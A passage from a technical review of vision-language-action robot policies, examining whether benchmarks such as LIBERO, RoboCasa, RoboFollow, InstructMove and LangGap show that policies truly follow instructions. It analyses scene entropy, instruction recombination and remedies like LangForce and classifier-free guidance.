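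The LIBERO results are mixed on whether LangForce's improvement came from resolving ambiguity. If it did, the improvement should be greatest on Goal, where ten tasks share a scene. Success rose by 2.0 points on Goal, compared with 3.2 on Long, where nearly every scene has one task. But Goal had little room to improve, since the original policy failed in only 13 of 500 trials. LangForce cut these failures to 3, a reduction of 77%, compared with 67% on Object, 64% on Spatial and 40% on Long. The reduction was largest on Goal, but not much smaller on Object and Spatial, where the instruction adds little.

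The RoboCasa results allow a better comparison because they include the vision-only policy for every task. Grouped by type of task, the average success rates are:

| Task group | Without the instruction | Original policy | LangForce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into a cabinet, drawer or microwave, then close it (6 tasks) | 54.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |
| From a tray (5 tasks) | 44.8% | 39.2% | 47.2% |
| From a cutting board (5 tasks) | 45.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% |
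| From a placemat (4 tasks) | 32.5% | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| From a plate (4 tasks) | 42.0% | 58.5% | 58.5% |

In the first two groups, the policy without instructions did better than the original policy, so the instruction was evidently not what the original policy lacked. LangForce still gained 6.5 points on average on these eleven tasks, compared with 3.2 on the other thirteen. The placemat tasks gained ten points, which fits the theory, but the plate tasks, where the instruction seems to matter most, didn't improve. With only 50 trials per task, differences of a few points between groups could be due to chance, but the pattern still suggests that much of the improvement on RoboCasa has little to do with following instructions.

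The strongest evidence for LangForce comes from a real-robot experiment with ambiguous training scenes. Lian and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene. LangForce put the requested vegetable in the basket in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the original policy. In a similar experiment with coloured blocks, LangForce succeeded with a colour absent from the demonstrations in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2 for the original policy. The paper doesn't separate wrong choices from bad grasps when reporting failures, so better arm control could explain part of the difference.

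LIBERO-CF, the benchmark from *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), would be a more direct test. It has 50 tasks that the policy rarely or never saw in training, and it measures how often the gripper touches the named object, whether or not the robot completes the task. Guo and colleagues have tested LangForce on RoboFollow, whose scenes also allow several tasks.

Lian and colleagues call recording ambiguous scenes the fundamental long-term solution. They offer LangForce as a way to get more out of the many existing datasets that would be expensive to record again.

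## RoboFollow: training scenes in which several tasks are possible

RoboFollow consists entirely of ambiguous scenes like those Lian and colleagues recommend recording. Guo and colleagues built the benchmark in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator, with 75 tasks for a two-armed robot in six starting scenes. They fine-tuned nine existing policies on a training set of 50 demonstrations per task, or 3,750 in total. Every scene allows at least four tasks, so a policy can't do well even on the training tasks without using the instruction. The best policies learned to use it, but they often failed when familiar words appeared in new combinations.

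### How ambiguous the scenes are

Four of the scenes have 16 tasks each, one has seven and one has four. With each scene weighted by its share of the demonstrations, the scene entropy is

H(T|S) = (64/75) log₂ 16 + (7/75) log₂ 7 + (4/75) log₂ 4 = 3.413 + 0.262 + 0.107 = 3.782 bits.

If each run can complete only one task and testers request all 75 equally often, a policy without instructions can succeed in at most 6 of every 75 trials, or 8%.

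The same method gives 0.880 bits for LIBERO. The ten tasks in the Goal suite's single scene account for 0.83 bits. The other 0.05 bits come from the Long suite, which has an entropy of 0.2 bits, the value for ten tasks when two share a scene ((2/10) × log₂ 2 = 0.2). A policy without instructions can therefore succeed in at most 90% of Long trials, which is consistent with the 86.0% that Lian and colleagues' vision-only policy achieved.

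### What the tests change

RoboFollow's four families of tasks cover spatial relations, object properties, the route and final orientation of an object, and simple logic such as "if A then do B else do C". In a spatial task, the table might hold several similar blocks, and the robot has to pick up the one to the right of the red ball.

Guo and colleagues test each family under trained conditions and with three kinds of change. The first changes the layout, for example by swapping the red and green balls so that the same instruction refers to a different block. The second keeps the trained layout but changes the instruction, for example to ask for the block to the left of the red cylinder. The robot has learned to pick up that block under another description, but the training data never combine "left" with "red cylinder". The third changes both the layout and the instruction. The required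 movements all occur in the training data, so a policy never needs a new one.

The intent score gives credit for choosing the right object, place, route or logical branch, even if the robot then fails to grasp the object, and the execution score gives credit for completing each step. A fifth of each score depends on the robot stopping once it has finished the task.

The table shows intent scores for π0.5, which had the highest average of the nine policies. The last column gives its average when the instruction was empty.

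| Test | Spatial relations | Object properties | Route and orientation | Logic | Average | Average with empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained conditions | 99.1% | 100.0% | 85.0% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 14.9% |
| Objects moved | 45.5% | 77.5% | 66.9% | 34.0% | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| Instruction recombined | 58.0% | 32.4% | 30.0% | 33.6% | 38.5% | 14.3% |
| Both changed | 44.9% | 34.2% | 42.5% | 22.9% | 36.1% | 12.0% |

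Over all the tests, π0.5 averaged 55.7% with the instruction and 12.3% without it. On the trained spatial tasks, it completed 98.8% with the instruction and 6.3%, or one task in sixteen, without it, so it clearly used the words. Its average execution score was 53.0%, so it lost most of its points by choosing the wrong task and few through clumsy movement.

π0 and ACoT-VLA, another VLA policy, also averaged about 93% under trained conditions, but only 27% and 39% on recombined instructions. OpenVLA-OFT scored just 17.5% under trained conditions, barely more than π0.5 without an instruction. It had hardly learned the tasks, so its low scores elsewhere say little about recombining words.

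Moving the objects in the spatial family reduced six of the nine policies' intent scores to zero, including π0's, which had been 98.2%. A policy that treats "the block to the right of the red ball" as the name of a fixed spot on the table would fail this way.

The results for route and orientation are stranger, because those "recombined" instructions only reword trained tasks. For example, "avoid passing over the red slab" becomes "pass over the green slab", which means the same route under the benchmark's convention. π0.5 completed none of these tasks, and no other policy completed more than 2%. π0.5's intent and execution scores were both about 30%, so the robot probably picked up the right slab and then went wrong. Choosing the final orientation at random would sometimes have been right, so the policies may have learned to associate phrases with movements that were wrong for these instructions.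 A quirk of the scoring could also explain such uniform failure.

A small test on a real robot fits the general pattern. π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with trained instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones. Those six successes all came from two of the eight new instructions, both about blue objects.

### Why a policy can learn sentences as labels

An ambiguous scene forces a policy to tell the instructions apart, but not to learn how their parts combine. In the spatial family, each of the 16 tasks has three wordings. A policy could memorise these 48 sentences and map each to one of 16 movements. It could reach the same training loss as a policy that has learned the meanings of "left", "red" and "cylinder" separately, because both resolve all 4 bits of uncertainty about the task. The two policies would differ only on sentences absent from training.

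The drop on recombined instructions suggests that the tested policies had learned something close to such labels. π0.5 still scored more than twice as high with these instructions as it did with none, so labels may not be the full explanation. But a policy that matched each new sentence to the most similar trained one would also produce the right movement some of the time.

RoboFollow's fixed layouts make memorising easier. In training, objects shift by only one or two centimetres, so each instruction always refers to nearly the same spot. If a red ball is always on the left and a green ball always on the right, a policy can learn "red ball" as "reach left". If the balls swapped places in half of the demonstrations, that rule would succeed only half the time, as would a policy that looked at the balls but ignored the instruction. To do better, a policy would have to find the named ball in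 the image.

Training data therefore need several instructions for the same layout and several layouts for the same instruction. RoboFollow provides several instructions for the same layout but hardly varies the layout for a given instruction, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test more varied training layouts. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, SmolVLA likewise memorised where objects usually stood, although the five objects on the table allowed up to 2.3 bits of scene entropy.

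### The remedies that Guo and colleagues tried

The researchers tested remedies only on the object-properties family, with policies trained on its 16 tasks. The table gives intent scores.

| Policy | Trained conditions | Objects moved | Instruction recombined | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.6% | 75.7% | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| π0.5 with guidance at 1.2 | 55.9% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 31.2% |
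| π0.5 with guidance at 1.5 | 43.6% | 37.8% | 28.6% | 24.6% |
| Policy built on Qwen3-VL-4B | 67.9% | 6.3% | 31.1% | 14.8% |
| The same, also trained on general image questions | 60.1% | 3.5% | 26.4% | 18.9% |
| The same, also trained on questions about these scenes | 68.2% | 0.0% | 21.8% | 0.0% |
| The same, with both kinds of question | 66.6% | 2.9% | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| LangForce | 65.1% | 6.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% |

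Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the effect of the instruction while the robot runs. The policy predicts one movement with the instruction and one without it, then computes

guided movement = without + w × (with − without).

A scale of w = 1 leaves the behaviour unchanged, and larger values push it further along the difference between the predictions with and without an instruction. Raising w above 1 made π0.5 perform worse in every test. Guo and colleagues suggest that in a scene with 16 tasks, the prediction without an instruction is a guess among many movements, so the difference is mostly noise.

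RoboFollow also tested a stronger vision-language model. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 19 of 20 questions about the scene correctly, while PaliGemma, used as the baseline for π0.5, answered only one. The policy built on Qwen still did worse than π0.5 throughout. However, it had not fully learned even the trained tasks, and π0.5 had already been trained on large robot datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language model. Question answering is also a poor guide to what a policy has learned. After fine-tuning, π0.5 answered only three of the 20 questions correctly, although it nearly always chose correctly under trained conditions.

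LangForce rewards a close link between instruction and action. The plain Qwen policy is its best comparison because LangForce normally uses the same language model. LangForce made little difference to the score under trained conditions and lowered it from 31.1% to 18.6% on recombined instructions. The scenes left plenty of ambiguity for the instructions to resolve. But a policy that memorises whole sentences already links them closely to actions, so strengthening that link need not teach it how the words combine.

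Doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task raised the score on recombined instructions only a little, from 33.5% to 37.8%. Adding paraphrases did not steadily raise this score, which was 31.6% with one wording per task, 37.8% with three and 32.0% with five. Five wordings did better than one, however, when the objects had moved (79.0% against 72.8%) and when both layout and instruction had changed (53.0% against 41.5%).

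*CoBoVLA* (2026) proposes to teach recombination from text alone. Its language component turns each sentence into discrete codes that are meant to represent separate parts of the meaning. The training text includes 191 new instructions that recombine the actions, objects and places in LIBERO's 40 instructions but have no demonstrations. The tests include two-step commands that join pairs of tasks from the shared Goal scene. The first stage of training excludes those pairs.

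### New objects and layouts in InstructMove

*InstructMove* also requires every scene to have at least two feasible targets, but it varies the objects and layouts much more than RoboFollow. It uses 1,757 simulated objects and has 100 training episodes for each task dataset. In one task, the robot must pick the named item from six objects of different categories. In another, the three candidates belong to one category and differ in colour, size, shape or material. In a spatial task, the robot must pick one of two objects of the same category by its position, such as the one behind a reference object.

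The table shows how often the gripper reached the right object, next to the rate expected from picking a candidate at random.

| The instruction gives | Random choice | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | Motus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 17% | 34% | 82% | 76% | 41% |
| Attribute | 33% | 44% | 81% | 76% | 69% |
| Spatial relation | 50% | 36% | 46% | 50% | 51% |

π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 used categories and attributes well. On spatial relations, no policy did better than a guess between the two matching objects. The spatial task used a different robot from the other two, but that is unlikely to explain results so close to chance.

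RoboFollow then held 100 scenes fixed and changed only the instruction. π0.5 reached the original target in 74% of runs and, when asked for a different visible object, reached that object in 72%. In Jiang and colleagues' test on LIBERO Object, the same policy went for the newly requested object in only 13% of trials. Each LIBERO Object scene had one target in training, whereas the target in InstructMove varies along with the layout. The two tests differ in other ways, but the contrast is what one would expect from scene–task coupling.

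The instruction had much less influence on whether the robot acted at all. π0.5 reached for some object in every run when the instruction was empty, and in 99% of runs when the instruction named an object that wasn't there.

In a real-robot test with at least five similar distractors, π0.5 reached the right object in 19 of 50 trials after training on 200 real demonstrations and in 26 after training on 200 simulated ones. After training on 2,000 simulated and 200 real demonstrations, it succeeded in 34. The simulated data contained more varied examples of each category, which probably helped the policy recognise the target.

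### Two outcomes from one starting state

*HapTile* (Alian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler version of the principle with a real robot. The dataset has 1,726 demonstrations of 38 tasks, recorded with touch sensors in the gripper. Each task has two possible target states, and the instruction specifies which one the robot should produce from the same initial conditions. If the two states are equally common and the objects identify the task, the scene entropy is 1 bit and a policy without instructions can succeed in at most half of the trials.

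This makes the instruction necessary with little extra effort, because the operator can use the same objects for both outcomes. However, Alian and colleagues designed their experiments to compare touch sensing with vision, not to test whether policies follow instructions. Diffusion Policy, which received images, touch data and the robot's own position but no instruction, turned a bottle upright in up to nine of ten trials. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the testers probably requested only one of the two outcomes. Alian and colleagues also recorded everything in one laboratory scene.

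### Adding tasks to LIBERO's scenes

*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) added 59 tasks to existing LIBERO scenes. Without further training, π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. When only the destination changed, the model failed in all 260 trials. Hou and Zhao then fine-tuned it on scripted demonstrations of some of the new tasks.

| Fine-tuning tasks | New tasks tested | Success before | Success after |
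|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | 1 | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new and 1 original | 5 | 0% | 28% |
| The same 5 new and 40 original | 5 | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | 16 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| The same 16 new and 40 original | 16 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The policy could score 90% without using language, since it had only one task to learn. The 28% is also weak evidence of instruction following, because a policy that always did the same one of the five new tasks would score 20%, which is only four fewer successes in 50 trials.

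Adding the 40 original tasks lowered the success rate to 4%. If the first six tasks share a scene, as the paper's description suggests, their entropy is log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits. Including the original tasks lowers the average entropy to about 1.1 bits, because most of them are the only task in their scene. But both policies trained for the same number of steps, so the policy with the larger dataset also trained on each new demonstration fewer times.

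Hou and Zhao attribute the poor results with many tasks to a fundamental limitation of current VLA policies. RoboFollow gives reason to doubt this, because π0.5 learned 75 tasks in that study and usually chose correctly under trained conditions. The training method may explain the difference. Hou and Zhao used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, and trained on eight examples at a time. They also report only whether the robot completed the task, so some failures may have come from bad grasps.

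### The limits of fine-tuning on a small simulated set

Most of these experiments fine-tune a broadly pretrained policy on at most a few thousand demonstrations. If the policy then fails, it may never have been able to combine words, or fine-tuning may have overwritten that ability. *InstructMove* acknowledges this problem and uses small training sets partly to preserve the policies' existing abilities.

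RoboFollow offers limited evidence against forgetting as the main cause. Between 2,000 and 6,000 steps of fine-tuning, π0.5's score on recombined instructions rose from 31.5% to 37.8%, while its score with moved objects fell from 79.2% to 75.7%. This comparison would not show any damage done in the first 2,000 steps.

The small number of combinations may matter too. In the self-exploration study discussed with BC-Z and RT-1, a robot recombined words much better after learning from a larger grid of verbs, adjectives and nouns. RoboFollow's blocks, balls and bowls allow few combinations, which are easy to memorise, so Guo and colleagues don't rule out that broader data would help.

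### What the developers of π0.7 report

The largest test of broader data comes from the company Physical Intelligence. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a successor to π0.5 on demonstrations from many robots, runs by earlier policies (including failures), public robot datasets, videos of people and material from the web. Besides the task, the training prompts can include the current step, the speed and quality of the run, and an image of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. These details explain differences between runs that a short command does not.

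In tests in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from training, all cluttered enough to allow many tasks, π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than π0.5 and its successor π0.6. It was also tested on tasks that contradict the training data. The demonstrations put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and π0.7 could do the reverse when asked, while the earlier policies struggled.

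Another reversed task was to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the demonstrations only went the other way. Success depended on images of the intended outcome, which a separate network generated from the instruction. That network had learned from images and videos on the web and did much of the interpreting, so the result doesn't show that robot data alone taught the policy to follow the instruction.

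Ai and colleagues retrained π0.7 without the 20% of the robot data that had the most varied tasks. This version did substantially worse on short, unfamiliar tasks than one trained without a random 20%. Both versions lost the same amount of data, so the result supports recording more varied tasks. It doesn't show whether the benefit came from more tasks per scene, more tasks overall, more varied wording or a wider range of movements.

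Outsiders can't settle this, because computing the scene entropy would require a list of scenes and the tasks recorded in each, and most of the data are private. They also can't check how new the test tasks were. Even Ai and colleagues concede that they can't determine which tasks are truly unseen in a dataset this large, since a related skill may appear under another label or as part of a different task. They report success rates of 60% to 80% on tasks or task–robot pairings that they consider new, and often above 90% on familiar ones. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes the results as the first signs of compositional generalization, the ability to recombine known skills.
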